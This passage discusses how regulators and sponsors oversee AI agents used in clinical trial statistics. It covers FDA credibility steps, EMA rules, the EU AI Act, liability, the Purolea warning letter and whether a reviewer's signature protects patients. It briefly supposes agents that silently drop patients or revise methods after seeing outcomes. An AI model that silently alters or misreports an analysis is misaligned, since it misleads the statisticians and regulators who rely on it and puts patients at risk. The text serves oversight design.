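| 1. Question of interest | States the question that the AI helps to answer | How much does the drug lower HbA1c at 24 weeks, given the missing readings? |
| 2. Context of use | Describes the AI's role and any other evidence that will count | The agent picks one method, and no other analysis counts towards the main result. |
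| 3. Model risk | Rates influence and consequence | Both are high, because the choice stands alone and patients could end up with an ineffective drug. |
| 4. Credibility plan | Plans tests that suit the risk | The team will run the agent on simulated trials with a known drug effect and various reasons for missing readings. |
| 5. Execution | Carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA | The team tests the exact version of the agent that it will use in the trial. |
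| 6. Documentation | Reports the results and any departures from the plan | The report gives the average error, the false positive rate and every failed run. |
| 7. Adequacy | Decides whether the AI is good enough for this use | If the agent often picks a method that exaggerates the effect, the team changes its role or drops it. |

Step 4 is the hardest to apply to an agent. Much of what the FDA asks for, such as the AUC and the training data, suits a model that predicts something. The agent in this trial outputs a choice of method, which has no AUC. If the company builds on a model that somebody else trained, the FDA also asks what data that model was trained on, which a company renting a commercial language model usually can't find out.

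Simulation is more practical. If the team simulates 1,000 trials of a useless drug, sound analyses should find a significant effect in about 50 of them. With that many trials, the team can measure a false positive rate of 5 per cent to within about 1.4 percentage points.

If a statistician has to approve the agent's choice, the FDA wants the company to test the person and the AI as a team, not just the AI. Because nobody will carefully review 1,000 simulated trials, the statistician could review 50, including some in which the agent has made a bad choice. This would show how often the approval step stops a mistake.

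The FDA lists several options if the agent fails: adding other evidence so that the AI has less influence, testing more rigorously or adding data, introducing controls, changing the modelling approach, and rejecting or revising the proposed use. In this trial, the statisticians could specify two other imputation methods in advance and claim success only if all three analyses support the drug. Or they could limit the agent to helping with the statistical analysis plan, which would then specify one method.

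The FDA also expects companies to keep monitoring AI that stays in use and to repeat some of the tests if a change affects its performance. A vendor's mid-trial update to a language model could be such a change.

### What the EMA expects

In its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicines lifecycle, the EMA treats AI that transforms, analyses or interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a late-stage trial, it expects the company to lock the preprocessing and all models, and document them in the statistical analysis plan, before anyone opens the data that will test the hypothesis. It does not accept models that keep learning during such a trial. If the company makes an unplanned change after opening the data, the EMA regards the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

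An agent that revises its method after seeing the outcomes cannot produce the main result of a late-stage trial submitted to the EMA, however good the revision is.

In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence in drug development. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes them as high-level and not formal guidance, though the law firm expects them to shape later guidance. Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice* lists the first four as human-centred design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use. They are too general to settle whether an agent may choose an imputation method. But "context of use" is also a central term in the FDA draft, so a company that has worked through the draft's seven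 steps has probably done much of what both agencies want.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act places most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Analysing clinical study data is not a listed use. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) likewise concludes that most AI in the medicines lifecycle will fall outside the high-risk requirements.

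The Act also has two exemptions for research. It does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research on an AI system before the system goes on the market or into service, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

The first exemption probably covers an agent that a university builds only to analyse its own cohorts, but it doesn't cover a commercial coding agent, because the developer also sells that agent for other purposes. Falling outside the exemption doesn't make the commercial agent high-risk, since that classification depends mainly on intended use.

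The requirements change if research software is used in patient care. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to develop a model that predicts brain injury, then wants doctors to use the model in the emergency department. The model may be a medical device and a high-risk AI system, even though the agent that built it was neither.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

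Most research groups can therefore treat Article 14 as a useful checklist, not a legal duty. The requirement that overseers have authority is easy to neglect. For example, a junior statistician may spot a bad cohort rule but be unable to delay a submission that the rest of the company is waiting for.

### Studies that never reach a regulator

The FDA draft and the EMA paper don't apply to an academic study of hospital records or tumour samples whose results go only to a journal. They become relevant if a company later uses the study to support an application. Many academic drug trials, however, need a regulator's permission to start, even if nobody plans to market the drug.

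Ethics committees concentrate on consent, privacy and risks to participants. They are likely to ask whether patient data will go to the company that runs the language model, but less likely to ask how the agent will choose its covariates. Studies of data without identifying details often do not need a full ethics review.

Organisations that share data mainly control where the data go. PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records to researchers, forbids users from passing restricted data to third parties, including through an ordinary online chatbot. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health told users of its restricted genomic data not to share generative AI models trained on those data. These rules protect patients' privacy, but they don't prevent errors in the analysis, such as treating each cell as a separate patient.

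Journals come closest to asking about methods. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to describe any use of AI for data analysis in the methods section. It doesn't allow AI systems as authors, and it holds the human authors responsible for the work. It requires researchers to register clinical trials before the first patient enrols, but doesn't require registration for observational studies, where an agent has the most freedom to choose its methods.

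An academic group could therefore meet all these requirements without telling anyone that its agent fitted 100 models. Reviewers are also less likely to catch an error in the group's analysis than in a drug application. The FDA normally receives patient-level data with an application, so its statisticians can rerun the main analysis, whereas journal reviewers rarely have the data or the time.

### The warning letter to Purolea

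On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer. According to Outsourced Pharma (2026), it was the agency's first warning letter with a separate section on the inappropriate use of AI. Purolea had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, and its quality unit had not adequately reviewed these documents.

The inspectors also found that the firm had distributed drugs without *process validation*, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The firm replied that it hadn't known validation was legally required because, in the letter's words, the AI agent "never told you it was required" (quoted in Axendia, 2026).

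AI was only one of the firm's problems. AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again* also mentions insects and filth in the facility, and a failure to test finished drugs for microbes before release. An attorney interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

The letter, sent to one firm, doesn't create or change any rules for research analysis. It is based on parts 210 and 211 of the federal drug regulations, as Manufacturing Chemist notes. Those parts govern manufacturing, and trial statisticians work under different rules.

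Still, the FDA would probably respond in much the same way to a trial statistician who failed to check whether hazard ratios stayed constant and gave the excuse that the agent hadn't suggested it. Purolea's mistake also differs in kind from most of those in the Moorfields experiment. The firm relied on AI to identify what the work required, so a reviewer who only checked the AI's documents for errors could have missed the same requirement.

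### A pilot in early-phase trials

The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme to evaluate how AI could improve early-phase trials, in which researchers typically study a drug's safety and dose in small groups of people. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics have asked the agency to clarify the pilot's purpose, set specific goals and metrics, and consider aligning its thinking with that of other regulators.

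If the FDA's pilot measures only the time saved, an analysis agent that silently drops 3 per cent of patients will look like a success. The FDA would learn more by comparing the agents' results with an independent reanalysis. Although early trials are often exploratory, errors in them could matter quickly because the results can determine which dose the next patients receive.

### Who answers for a wrong analysis

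The sponsor has the broadest responsibility. Under ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, a sponsor can hand work to a contractor but keeps ultimate responsibility for it. Drawing on the Purolea case, Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) similarly advises companies that they remain fully responsible for anything AI generates, including its omissions. A sponsor that submits a wrong estimate is therefore responsible for it even if an agent produced it.

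The *investigator*, usually a doctor who runs the trial at one hospital, is responsible for the participants there and for the data the hospital reports. In a large company trial, investigators seldom choose the imputation method. In a small academic study, one person may be the sponsor, investigator and lead author, and must then answer for an agent's choices without help from a company's statisticians or quality unit.

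The statistician is responsible for the statistical work. ICH E9 expects a person with suitable qualifications and experience in this role. That still applies when an agent is used, but what the statistician has to check changes, because she can't take responsibility for a model formula she hasn't read. If a wrong analysis leads to a lawsuit, her employer is usually more likely to be sued than she is.

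The *vendor* that supplies the agent owes its customer mainly what is in their contract, and contracts for general-purpose AI often include few guarantees about accuracy. A sponsor should therefore negotiate terms that matter for a trial, such as advance notice of model updates, access to logs, and how long the version it tested will stay available.

New EU product liability rules explicitly treat software as a product, so an injured person could seek compensation from the maker of defective software. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient harmed by an ineffective drug would still struggle to prove that faulty code caused the harm, because the sponsor, its statisticians and a regulator all made decisions between the coding error and the prescription.

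Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) also warns that AI errors can be hard to attribute afterwards, and that a submission based on AI output without independent human validation may not meet the FDA's data integrity standards. The law firm describes the final legal safeguard, in all the frameworks it considers, as review by a qualified person who can independently assess whether the output is accurate and complete. By that standard, a reviewer would have to examine more than the agent's summary.

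### Can a signature protect patients?

All these arrangements rely on a person who signs, and signing can become a formality. A statistician might receive 40 proposed changes a week from an agent that is nearly always right. Reviewing each one properly would take an hour, and she has other work. After a few months, she might approve most of them from the summary. The company could then blame her if an analysis was wrong, but her signature would hardly make patients any safer.

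Defenders of the signature can reply that it affects what people do before they sign. A statistician who may have to explain an analysis to an inspector has a reason to refuse a change she doesn't understand. An AI agent has no career or professional reputation to lose. A signature also identifies someone to question if a problem emerges years later.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the threat of blame works best when mistakes are discovered. Many silent errors are never discovered, and a statistician who has approved several without consequences may conclude that her quick checks are good enough.

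Regulators don't have to accept a signature as proof of review. In the Purolea case, the FDA objected to the lack of adequate review, and a signature on every document wouldn't have met that objection. The agency also wants to test the human-AI team, which would measure what the reviewer catches.

A company can apply that idea to its own approvals. If the statistician has accepted all 200 of the agent's latest proposals, either the proposals are excellent or she has stopped checking them. Planting a few errors in the proposals would help show which. If she misses most of the errors, the company should first ask whether she has enough time and information, and whether she can reject a proposal without being overruled. If the company can't give her the time, information and authority she needs, specifying the analysis method in the plan or letting an automatic test choose it will do more for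 patients than requiring another approval.
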